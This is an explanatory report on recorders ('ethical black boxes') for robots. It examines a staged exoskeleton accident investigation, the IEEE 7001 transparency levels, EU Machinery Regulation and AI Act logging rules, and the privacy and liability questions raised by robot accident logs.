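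The exoskeleton, made by Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kilograms and attaches to the upper arms and forearms. Sensors pick up the electrical activity of the wearer's biceps and triceps, and motors at the elbows help bend and straighten the arms. The recorder consisted of a small computer in the exoskeleton, which collected the data, and a laptop, which received them over Bluetooth and saved them. It logged 12 values each second: four muscle readings, two decision signals that activated the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

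In the scenario, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes onto high shelves, while his colleague Mike checks the labels and supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, which Paul denies. Against his manager's advice, Paul goes back to work before another supervisor arrives. A box falls on his face and a colleague finds him unconscious. The paramedic cannot move his injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff.

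Student volunteers played most of the parts in a room set up with shelves and boxes. Only the one playing Paul knew the full scenario, and nobody had lines to learn. When Paul was due to be hurt, the team paused the action and helped him into position on the floor. The investigators arrived afterwards, inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed everyone, and then read the log.

The investigators soon realised they had two accidents to explain. They had competing accounts of the fall. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and had kept him from shielding his face. His manager thought Paul was still upset from the scuffle and had made a wrong movement. All the values in the log dropped to zero at the time of the fall, which the investigators took as proof that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the team had disconnected it.

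This is the trials' best evidence that a recorder is useful. The paramedic's trouble with the stiff arm already supported Paul, and an investigator without a log might well have suspected a power failure. But the log showed that the failure happened at the moment of the fall, which made it much harder to blame the accident on Paul's nerves. The investigators still criticised him for ignoring his manager and working unsupervised.

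The investigators were less successful with the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, so Paul might not have pushed Mike. The investigators could not be confident of this because a fault that day had kept the muscle readings out of the log.

Even a complete log might not have shown whether Paul pushed Mike. A shove can last less than a second, so a recorder making one record a second could miss it. Paul could also have pushed with his body weight while keeping his elbows still. There may not have been a correct answer, because the written scenario doesn't specify whether he pushed Mike, and the volunteers improvised.

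In the published paper, Winfield and colleagues describe the investigators' confidence about the scuffle as "low". In what appears to be an earlier draft, they called it "reasonable", based on the same evidence. "Low" is the better description, but the change suggests that nobody had asked the investigators to rate their confidence on a fixed scale.

### What the zeros meant

A record full of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder failed. The paper reports this, but a page earlier it calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss. If the laptop wrote a zero whenever a value failed to arrive, a lost Bluetooth connection would have produced the same record as an exoskeleton without power. The investigators could be sure the exoskeleton had lost power because the stiff arm and Paul's account also indicated it.

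They might have realized from the temperature column that the zeros were not real measurements, since an elbow motor in a warehouse does not cool to zero in one second. But an elbow position or torque of zero could be real. A recorder should therefore leave a missing value blank instead of writing a number that the sensor might have produced.

The heartbeat record, an idea that came out of the debriefing, would help further. To tell all the cases apart, the recorder would also have to make regular entries of its own:

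| Robot's heartbeat | Recorder's own entries | Likely explanation for missing sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Continue | A fault in the sensor or in how the recorder logs it |
| Stops | Continue | The robot has failed, or its connection to the recorder has |
| Stops | Stop | The recorder has failed, and the robot may or may not be working |

The middle case remains ambiguous with a wireless link like the one in the trial. A cable, or a recorder inside the robot with its own battery, would make a broken connection much less likely.

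One of the investigators' four recommendations was an alarm to warn the wearer if the exoskeleton's muscle sensors fail. But the paper reports only that the recorder did not capture the sensors' data and that the exoskeleton was otherwise working normally, so the sensors may have been fine. If they were, the investigators recommended a change to the robot because of a fault in the recorder.

They also recommended keeping co-workers at a safe distance, making a senior manager's order to stop work binding, and building in a fail-safe so that a power cut cannot freeze the exoskeleton under load. The interviews alone were enough to support the first two, which concern working practices. The fail-safe is the most valuable of the four recommendations, and the log provided much of the evidence for it.

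Staging the accident safely also left a flaw in the evidence. To protect the volunteer, the team cut the power while he was not moving a box. The investigators concluded that the power had failed while Paul was lifting one, as the story had it. Just before the torque readings dropped to zero, they would probably have shown an arm without a load, but the investigators either did not check or could not tell from the data. In a real accident, that discrepancy would have been a good reason to doubt Paul's account.

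### Making sense of the log

The investigators had trouble understanding the data from the muscle sensors and the control system. Blank or zero muscle readings probably made this harder. At 12 values a second, an hour's work produces 43,200 numbers. It is hard to spot an arm that stops moving in a plain table of that size, so the investigators asked for plotting and replay software.

The investigators also wished they had an exoskeleton expert on the team who could ask the manufacturer detailed questions about the log. They interviewed a manufacturer's representative, played by Appolinaire Etoundi, a roboticist and co-author of the paper. But a company under investigation should not be the only one able to explain its data. Investigators would have the same difficulty with any unusual robot, because they have to know what a normal torque looks like.

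The debriefing did not resolve a disagreement about whether to read the log before the interviews. The investigators felt that they should have, because they could then have asked more pointed questions. For example, someone who knows the second at which the power failed can ask Paul exactly what his arms were doing at that moment. But they also saw a risk in starting with the log, which can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. The apparent earlier draft includes their regret about not reading the log first, but not their warning about doing so.

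In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, a paper from the same project, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues warn that investigators and courts may give machine evidence more weight than testimony. They cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An investigator who had read the log first might have taken Mike's account of the push for a mistake, when the recorder could have missed the push.

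Investigators also need to ask witnesses of robot accidents open questions before pointed ones. Salvini and colleagues report a preliminary finding from interviews with investigators that people tend to describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, for example as shy or behaving oddly. A pilot would be unlikely to call the flight control system "a bit aggressive". If a neighbour says that the robot was ignoring Rose, the investigator has to find out what it actually did, and it is better to get the neighbour's description before mentioning that the sensors were broken.

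Much of the dilemma comes from fitting the investigation into one day. A real team could take everyone's account first, then read the log, then go back with specific questions. Or one investigator could read the log while the other interviewed people without knowing its contents. The role-plays suggest that the first interviews should happen soon, since people were leaving things out within minutes.

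### How much the trials prove

Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder had a "critical role" in supporting the exoskeleton investigation. However, no second team investigated the same accident without the log, so there is no measure of how much it added. The Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project* credits the investigators with deducing what happened "with reasonable accuracy", but nobody published a list of the facts they were meant to find or a count of how many they found.

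The team that proposed the recorder also scripted the staged accidents. A log can reveal a power failure or a software virus fairly easily. Harder cases are those where the robot worked as designed and still hurt someone, or where a faulty sensor gave a believable but false reading. The missing muscle data came closest to such a case, but the team had not planned that gap.

According to Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, Carl Macrae led the investigation in all three simulations. Winfield presents this as a strength, and it partly is, because Macrae is an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare. But he had also co-written the framework that the trials were meant to test and the 2020 plan that barred project researchers from the investigation team. He was not told what had happened in the accident, so he could not simply supply the answer. His success shows that an expert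 who helped design the method can use it, but a hospital safety officer with a manual might do much worse.

The paper argues that only the accident was simulated and that the investigation was real, but acknowledges that investigating a real accident would take weeks or months and involve more people. The apparent earlier draft also says that the findings had no real consequences, and puts three question marks after the point. The published version omits this difference, though it may be the most important one, since nobody stood to lose a job or a lawsuit. Tribonix lent the exoskeleton and helped plan the trial, so the investigators never had to deal with a company that withheld its log, disputed its meaning or had altered it.

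Winfield and colleagues concede that their trials are less repeatable than people expect of a scientific experiment, but they say this is true of any experiment with real robots and real people. That is a fair point about the acting, since no two scuffles will be the same. However, researchers who study people usually handle such variation with many participants and a comparison group, and these trials had neither.

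The investigation is also much easier to repeat than the accident. Once the team has a log, photographs and filmed interviews, it can give them to 20 pairs of investigators, leaving out the log for half of the pairs. The investigators could not question the witnesses themselves, but every pair would have the same evidence apart from the log, and the team could score their conclusions against the script. The 2020 plan already included written witness statements, and Webb and colleagues suggested using the role-play recollections as testimony in mock investigations.

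No independent group appears to have published a trial of this kind, with or without a comparison. The witnesses in the exoskeleton paper were students, and the accident and its investigation took one day, so cost is probably not the main obstacle.

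## IEEE 7001: transparency in measurable levels

A hospital buying a robot needs a way to specify how good its recorder must be. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, includes a scale for this. The project began in December 2016, and Winfield chaired its working group. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, published the standard in March 2022, and anyone can download it free (IEEE, 2022).

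The plan for IEEE 7001 included a recorder from the start. Winfield (2017), in *the infrastructure of life 2*, wrote that accident investigators would need logs from something like a flight data recorder, and that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without one. A standard cannot make this illegal, but it can define specific requirements for a law or contract to impose. Earlier guidance was too vague for that. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) concluded that the recommendations then available could not be used to certify a system as highly transparent.

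### How the levels work

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form the person can understand. A later version replaces "honest" with "truthful". Because the designers count as a source, a manual or a test report can make a robot more transparent, just as a log can.

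The standard has a separate scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A level requires a particular feature, document or process, and an assessor only has to check whether it is there. A well-designed system already meets level 1 or could easily do so. The working group set the higher levels beyond normal practice to push designers to do more.

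On the draft's scale for users, a robot reaches level 1 with a manual and level 2 with an interactive version of it. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if…?" The draft left level 5 undefined, but the working group later defined it as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, took this newer wording from an August 2021 draft and found no significant change in the published text that affected their study.

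The two versions also differ on how practical the levels are. Winfield and his co-authors wrote that some of the higher levels depended on continuing research, while the text that Schor and her co-authors quote describes every level as technically feasible. That seems optimistic for level 3 in a robot run by a neural network, because the network can easily produce an explanation, but it is harder to make sure the explanation is true.

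### The levels for accident investigators

The investigators' scale is cumulative, so a robot at one level must also meet all the levels below it. This is the draft's version for robots, as Winfield and colleagues abbreviated it, with examples from Rose's fall:

| Level | What the robot must have | What it might have shown in Rose's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot and can play it back | Rose on the kitchen floor, if the robot was facing her |
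| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times | The faulty sensor data and the robot's wandering |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | That the robot was searching for Rose |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | That it was searching because it had lost her location |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log | A replay of the robot's path around the flat |

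The published standard also covers software such as chatbots, so its wording has to be broader than this.

Read strictly, the scale would give a car's event data recorder a 0, because it stores neither the scene playback required at level 1 nor the date and time required at level 2. A cheap dashboard camera would reach level 1. The 2021 paper says that investigators need "event data recorders", but it means the equivalent of an aircraft's recorder. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that the simple recorders in driverless cars showed only what went wrong, not why. An airliner's recorder fits level 2 much better, and the autopilot settings it stores are close to the decisions required at level 3.

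An ethical black box belongs at level 3 or 4, depending on whether it logs reasons as well as decisions. But level 3 also requires the log to follow an existing standard. In 2021 there was none for robots in general, although Winfield and colleagues mention in a footnote that at least one open standard was in draft. Winfield's team published its draft for the ethical black box two months after IEEE 7001 came out. It is debatable whether a draft that is still unfinished counts as an "existing" standard. A manufacturer might have more success arguing that a ROS recording in the MCAP format qualifies.

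The team's exoskeleton recorder would reach level 2 at most, because it saved a plain table that followed no standard for robot logs. Its investigators asked for plotting and replay software, which level 5 requires. Such software would be much easier to provide than a log of reasons, so its place at the top of the scale is odd. A manufacturer that supplied excellent replay tools but no reasons would get no credit for the tools.

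The cumulative rule also undervalues some informative logs. Uber's data on the Tempe crash included the software's changing classifications of the woman, but a log in a proprietary format cannot score above level 2. A robot that saved bare decision codes in a standard format could reach level 3 even if investigators had no list of what the codes meant.

None of the abbreviated levels sets a sampling rate or a storage period, or requires protection against tampering. According to the 2021 paper, the draft specified what the recorder must do only "at a very generic level". A recorder that saved one sensor reading per hour, in a file the manufacturer could edit, would seem to satisfy level 2. A buyer would have to specify all three requirements separately, and for the care robot they would probably matter more than the difference between levels 2 and 3.

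Level 4 is the hardest to test. The recorder needs access to the internal workings of the robot's controller, which the interface for outside programs doesn't normally provide. A company selling general-purpose recorders would therefore need the manufacturer's help. If the controller is a neural network that generates text explaining its decisions, the manufacturer could simply log that text. The standard's definition of transparency ought to rule out false reasons, but an assessor who only checked that the log contained reasons would not notice them.

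### Assessing a toy and specifying a cleaner

The standard has two uses. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels an existing system has reached. A System Transparency Specification, written before or during design, sets out the levels a new system should reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with a fictional robot.

They assess RoboTED, a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot and a Wi-Fi connection. They assume that the manufacturer has added a log, because an earlier study of the toy's risks had found that accidents would be almost impossible to investigate without one. They therefore give RoboTED level 2 for investigators instead of 0. Several of the toy's risks are psychological, such as a child becoming addicted to it or believing that it cares for her. For these, the most useful evidence would be what the bear said, but the abbreviated wording of level 2 does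 not mention speech.

The specification is for a robot vacuum cleaner. A company called nextVac, which already makes cleaners for homes, wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. After visiting some of them and talking to staff, it chooses these levels:

| Group | Level | What nextVac will provide | Reason for going no higher, if given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide | The robot has few behaviours, and lights and sounds indicate them |
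| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2 | A design that is obviously a machine, lights and sounds that show what it is doing, visible cues to where the sensors are, and public information about stored data | None |
| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the system and its validation, and a simulation of the robot | None |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data | The robot has few behaviours and does not learn |
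| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, processes of ethical governance, and audit trails for all three | None |

The company would then turn these choices into a product specification, assess its ethical risks, and repeat the process until the design was feasible and dealt with the risks. The paper singles out the value of making a company justify the levels it leaves out. This is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because a purchaser can challenge a written reason more easily than an omission.

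The reasons given for investigators are open to challenge. The cleaner's small number of behaviours may justify leaving out level 4, since an engineer who knows the rules could often infer why it turned. But it is a poor reason to leave out replay tools, since even the exoskeleton's 12 values were hard to read. NextVac is also building a simulation for certifiers and could perhaps adapt it to replay a log.

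It is also unclear whether the cleaner could reach level 3. The example does not name a standard for its log to follow. Because the levels are cumulative, the robot must also record the situation around it for playback, without storing personal data, in buildings full of patients. A camera would almost certainly capture personal data. A laser scanner might show that somebody was standing in the way without identifying them, but it could miss a cable on the floor.

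### What the standard leaves open

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group, so a robot with an ordinary user manual and no log complies. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and want manufacturers to report the level for each group. Even so, the rule is far weaker than the standard's stated purpose, which AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* reproduces: it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

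The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not say which level is enough. Safety-critical systems are expected to need higher levels than others, but the choice depends on an assessment of each system's risks. This is reasonable for a standard that covers both surgical robots and music recommendations, but it means a company can choose a low level for its robot and still follow the standard.

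IEEE 7001 also specifies no data format and gives no design advice. The project originally had a wider aim. StandICT.eu's *ASV WG_P7001* says the standard would suggest mechanisms for improving transparency, such as secure storage of sensor and internal data. The published scope, quoted in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, says the standard does not advise designers on how to make a system transparent. A manufacturer that wants to build a recorder therefore has to look elsewhere for instructions.

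BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, sets out how to assess a robot's ethical risks. It is relevant to logs mainly because such an assessment can be used to decide whether a robot needs one. Winfield and his co-authors recommend using the assessment to choose the levels in IEEE 7001. In the RoboTED example, the hazards include the lack of a log, along with weak security and overheating batteries, and the remedy is to fit a recorder. The assessment can also be evidence after an accident, because it could show whether the manufacturer had foreseen the danger. If it is available to lawyers, it counts towards level 2 on the scale for lawyers.

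Designers can assess their own systems and may score them generously. IEEE has a certification programme, CertifAIEd, but IEEE (2022) gave it separate transparency criteria with up to three levels. A buyer could not read a robot's score on the five-level scale for investigators directly from a CertifAIEd certificate.

### Criticism from designers

In late 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who designed or built automated systems, the group that would have to implement the user levels, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 in an example from the standard, about either moderating videos or scoring loan applications. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

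Some of their objections were to the idea that the levels are testable. One software engineer said he could not answer yes or no to whether he had provided "accessible information", because the level did not say who the users were or what they needed to know. Another interviewee, a product manager, thought that explaining a refused loan could frustrate applicants unless they also learned how to improve their chances.

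The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. Half of those who rated level 2, interactive training material, thought it would be difficult to provide, compared with just over a third for each of levels 3 and 4. But these were impressions from a small sample, mostly in Europe. Many participants also built software rather than robots, and a robot's recent actions may be much harder to explain.

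The criticism applies less to the lower levels for investigators, because an assessor can check a robot's files to see whether it logs motor data. That check doesn't show whether the log would explain an accident, and nobody seems to have tested the scale with investigators.

### Use since publication

Winfield and colleagues said that two signs of success would be use of the standard on real systems and versions of it for particular fields, such as a 7001.1 for vehicles or healthcare. There is little sign of either. IEEE lists no active projects from the working group, and the OECD's catalogue has no use cases for the standard. This is weak evidence, since a company can use a standard without announcing it and another group could write the specialised versions. But no manufacturer appears to have published a 7001 assessment of a robot it sells.

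Researchers have made some use of IEEE 7001. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports an experiment that used the standard to design one condition, in which the robot gave people more and better information, supported by gestures and signs in the room. This condition followed the requirements for users and the public, not those for accident investigators. The University of Bath's record of the 2021 paper by Winfield and colleagues lists 95 citations.

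IEEE 7001 has not settled how to measure transparency. Karanxha and Ofem (2025), in *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 28 studies that proposed or applied methods for assessing it. They found the field fragmented, with many checklists and case studies whose results are hard to compare. The standard was meant to solve this problem, but some engineers may not know it exists. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering*, a review written in 2024 or later, found no published IEEE standards directly related to "Responsible AI".

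A newer international standard, iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), describes a common vocabulary for what organisations disclose about an AI system. This could help a hospital compare two suppliers' documents, but a shared vocabulary does not give the hospital a level of logging to require.

Robotics literature still cited IEEE 7001 in 2026, though not always as its main source on transparency. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists the standard among its references. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) takes its definition of transparency from the European Union's AI Act, which, unlike IEEE 7001, is binding.

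## Legal duties, privacy and who investigates

Seven years after Winfield called for the law to make recorders compulsory, no country appears to require an ethical black box. The European Union has come closest. From January 2027, its machine safety rules will require some robots to log part of the data such a recorder would hold, and its AI Act will add further duties. The EU has gone much further with cars, requiring an event data recorder in every new one since July 2024.

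### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, and therefore most robots. Two of its safety requirements concern logs.

One requires a machine to collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, whether or not the change was legitimate. For five years after each upload, the machine must also keep a log of these changes and of the safety software versions installed since it went on sale. An investigator would need this history to replay a robot's decisions.

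The other requirement applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. They must record data on how their safety software makes decisions and keep it for one year.

The duty to log decisions covers only software that has a safety function. Software that stops a robot before it hits someone clearly has one. Rose's fall alarm may not, because the requirements apply to hazards created by the machine itself, and the robot did not make her slip off a chair. If the alarm isn't covered, a manufacturer could comply without recording anything about why the robot didn't raise it.

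The meaning of "self-evolving" is also open to argument. Many robots run a neural network that the manufacturer trained before sale and that changes only with updates, so a manufacturer could argue that the network doesn't evolve. An authority might answer that the regulation elsewhere links the phrase to machine learning. The duty probably doesn't cover robots that follow hand-written rules, even though the reasons for their actions are the easiest to log.

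The regulation also exempts road vehicles, military and police machines, and most electrical household appliances for domestic use. A home robot vacuum cleaner would presumably be exempt, but nextVac's hospital version would not. It is unclear whether Rose's robot would be exempt. That is unfortunate, because an accident in a private home is less likely to have witnesses than one in a hospital.

Manufacturers must keep both logs "exclusively" to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the safety requirements. Neither Rose's family nor an independent investigator could use this rule to demand the logs. The restriction is good for privacy, but it means the logs serve a different purpose from an ethical black box. Lawyers may well argue over whether "exclusively" also prevents a court from ordering disclosure.

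Where relevant, an autonomous machine must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. This requirement resembles the explanation function that Winfield and his co-authors hope for, but the machine does not have to save the explanation, so an investigator might never see it.

### The AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act, reproduced in *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system could become a risk, and help its provider and user monitor it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use. There is no such list for robots, so their manufacturers have much more freedom to decide which events to log.

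Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the rule.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for sensitive uses such as education and biometrics will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

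Under the same amendment, Article 12 of the AI Act will not apply directly to AI in robots or other products that come under the Act as machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. That is a fair account of the plan, but much depends on the Commission's wording, which could require a proper recorder or repeat Article 12's general language.

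The Commission also has to reflect the AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. Such reporting may matter as much as the logs, because nobody has reliable figures on accidents with social robots.

Some robots could still come under Article 12 directly. A surgical robot might be covered as a medical device. From December 2027, a companion robot that inferred sadness from a resident's face could also need a log, because the list of sensitive uses includes emotion recognition. The requirement would apply because the robot reads faces, although its movement near frail people is the more obvious danger.

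A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

| | Ethical black box | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and movements | Yes | Only if part of a safety decision | Only if relevant to risk or monitoring |
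| Decisions | High-level decisions, ideally with reasons | Decisions by safety software | Unspecified "events" |
| Software changes | No continuous history | Yes | Changes that affect compliance |
| Storage period | Until overwritten, perhaps a day or two weeks | One year for decisions, five for software | At least six months |
| Main reader | Accident investigator | National authority | Provider, user and authorities |
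| Starts | Voluntary | 20 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Both laws require records that contain few details but are kept for a long time, whereas Winfield and colleagues want a detailed record of the recent past. An investigator would benefit from both. Neither law sets a common format or a sampling rate, and a manufacturer could comply with either without meeting level 3 of IEEE 7001.

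The idea of the recorder began in the UK. The Machinery Regulation is among the EU laws listed in the Windsor Framework for Northern Ireland, according to a memorandum on the amendment from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026).

### A delivery robot in Tempe

On 22 September 2023, a six-wheeled food delivery robot knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe. According to the police report, as summarised in *Can You Believe It?* (Carey, 2026), the woman waited for the robot to pass and then walked behind it. It reversed into her, moved off, and reversed into her again while she was on the ground. She had a four-inch cut near her elbow and later complained of back pain.

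The robot's maker, Starship Technologies, gave the police its video. The footage confirmed the injured person's description of what happened, according to The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes if one of these delivery robots* (2024).

The video does not seem to have shown why the robot reversed. Arizona requires a human agent to monitor such robots and be able to take control. The woman is suing Starship and an unnamed remote operator. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that her complaint alleges the operator either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. A log that marked each movement command as coming from the software or the operator would quickly show which happened. The remedy also depends on the answer, because retraining an operator would not fix a faulty sensor.

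News reports do not mention such a log, so it is impossible to tell whether Starship has one, has withheld it or never made it. The company blames the woman's negligence, earlier injuries and a third party, and says she has the burden of proof.

The case also shows how quickly a storage period can run out. Reports of the lawsuit appeared in July 2026, almost three years after the accident. If the EU's minimum periods had applied, Starship could have deleted the AI Act log in March 2024 and the safety decisions in September 2024, leaving only the software history. A better rule would make a company preserve everything as soon as it learns of an injury. Starship learned of this one when the police contacted it.

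### Accidents with humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have begun to injure people in public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks such cases through news reports and uses AI to write the summaries, so some details may be wrong.

When a humanoid robot was pushed in a Russian electronics shop, its reaction led to a physical struggle, and people had to restrain it. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) leaves open whether the robot was acting autonomously or under remote control.

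At a science museum in Xiangyang, China, a Unitree humanoid giving a martial arts demonstration kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports a settlement between her family and the museum's operator, but mentions no log. A settlement can compensate a family without establishing whether the robot performed the kick as programmed or departed from its routine. The first would mean the museum needed a barrier, and the second that every owner of that model needed a warning.

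In Chengdu, another humanoid collided with an elderly spectator during a demonstration. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the collision to a malfunction but doesn't explain what failed.

Demonstrations will remain a gap in Europe's logging rules. Under the Machinery Regulation, an exhibitor may show a machine that does not comply with the safety requirements if a visible sign says so and adequate measures protect people. A robot at a trade fair could therefore perform close to a crowd without the logs that would otherwise be required.

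### Logs in liability claims

Someone who sues over a robot injury usually has to prove things that only the company can see. CLM, an organisation for people who handle insurance claims, says a claimant would need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data from the time of the injury, the exact version of the AI model, and experts who can interpret them. It expects the first lawsuit over a serious injury by a home robot to involve intense disputes over proprietary data, as the early cases about Tesla's Autopilot did.

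An injured person may not know whom to sue. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* points out that in the US the candidates include the hardware maker, the AI model's developer, the company that combined the two, and an owner who gave a vague command. A good log could help distinguish between them. Suppose a robot crushes someone's hand while helping her up. If the log shows that the model commanded a gentle grip but the motor applied a hard one, that would suggest a hardware fault. A command for a hard grip would instead point towards the model's developer.

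The European Union is making it riskier for a company to lack evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Failure First, a site about failures of AI in robots. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive's preamble extends the presumption to products that lack the logging required by law.

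This gives a manufacturer a strong reason to install whatever log the law requires but little reason to record more, because a company cannot disclose data it never recorded. If the Machinery Regulation does not require a home robot to log a missed fall, the missing entry may not count against the manufacturer.

Manufacturers should want a good recorder even when their robots behave well. Rose's family might reasonably suspect that the robot knocked her over, and a reliable log of its position could show that it didn't. The same log could show that the design depended too heavily on one hub, so a company has to accept evidence that may hurt its case as well as help it.

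### A recorder in the bedroom

The privacy objection is easy to understand from Winfield and colleagues' example, the robot Pepper, which has two colour cameras and four microphones. They expect that its recorder would store sampled images and sound, what people type on its screen, what the robot says and where it is. Ideally, the recorder would also store spoken commands as both raw audio and text.

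At the draft standard's rate of one picture every 10 seconds, the logger would store 8,640 pictures a day. In a bedroom, some would show the resident undressing. The sound might include a conversation with her doctor, or her daughter talking on the phone about money. Michelle, who cleans the flat every week, would be recorded for an hour of her working day, and Barbara, the neighbour, would be recorded too. Neither agreed to this. Rose was becoming forgetful, so it might be hard to know whether she still understood what she had agreed to.

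Under European data protection law, consent is only one of several grounds for recording someone, so a visitor's refusal would not automatically make the recorder illegal. But a company may collect only what it needs for its purpose, so the recorder's proponents must show that investigators need bedroom pictures. CLM warns that a company could breach US children's privacy law if it lacks verifiable consent from the parents of a child under 13, and a visiting grandchild's parents may not know that the robot records anything.

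Recordings can also serve purposes other than safety. The delivery company Serve Robotics gave video from its robots to Los Angeles police to help convict a man who had tried to steal one, according to 404 Media's *Student Should Have a Healthy Looking BMI*. Few people would object to that use, but an insurer might want a care robot's log to dispute a claim, and a cleaning company might want it to check how long Michelle spent on the bathroom.

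A recorder can threaten privacy, but it can also help with some of a robot's other privacy risks. *Year of the Robot* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the 1X Neo, a $20,000 home robot that a remote worker can control to do a chore it has not learned. This in effect lets the worker into the home. A log of every remote session would let the owner check who had controlled the robot and when.

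### What protecting privacy would cost an investigation

The simplest protection is to delete data quickly. In Rose's case, 24 hours of data were enough, because her neighbour found her the same day. They would not be enough for someone who lay undiscovered over a weekend, or for a harm that develops over months.

It makes sense to keep different data for different periods, perhaps pictures and sound for a day or two and plain readings and decisions for a year. A year of readings would take up only about 4 gigabytes at the 11 megabytes a day estimated for a simple wheeled robot. Most of what investigators learned from Rose's recorder, such as the failing connection and the requests for help, would have survived in this smaller log. The log would be much less intrusive than a photograph, but it would still be sensitive, because the robot's movements and commands can reveal when someone gets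 up at night.

Storing all the data on the robot keeps it off company servers, where hackers or employees could get at it. But the only copy could then be lost along with the robot, and investigators would find it harder to compare robots. If 500 robots in 500 homes had the same intermittent fault, each owner might notice only that their own robot behaved oddly one afternoon. Sending out just the latest hash would solve neither problem.

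Encryption protects a stolen robot's data, but someone has to hold the key. If the manufacturer holds it, the family needs help from a company that may be at fault to read the log. If Rose holds it, nobody can read the log while she is unconscious. The designers could split the key among her family, the retirement complex and a regulator, so that any two of them could open the log together. This would slow the investigation, and if two of them lost their parts of the key, nobody could ever read the log.

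The most attractive rule would release the data only after an incident. It works well for an obvious injury, but someone has to notice the incident before the recorder overwrites the evidence. A robot that saved its log only when it detected a fall would have saved nothing in Rose's case, because it missed the fall. To preserve the log, paramedics would need a clearly marked button on the robot or instructions to switch the recorder off. The rule also works badly for near misses. For those, a company could release the readings and decisions but keep the pictures and sound sealed.

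None of these measures fully protects Michelle and Barbara, who have no control over the robot. Recording less would protect them best. The robot could stop saving pictures in bedrooms and bathrooms unless it detected something unusual, but an investigator would then have no images of any unusual event it failed to detect there.

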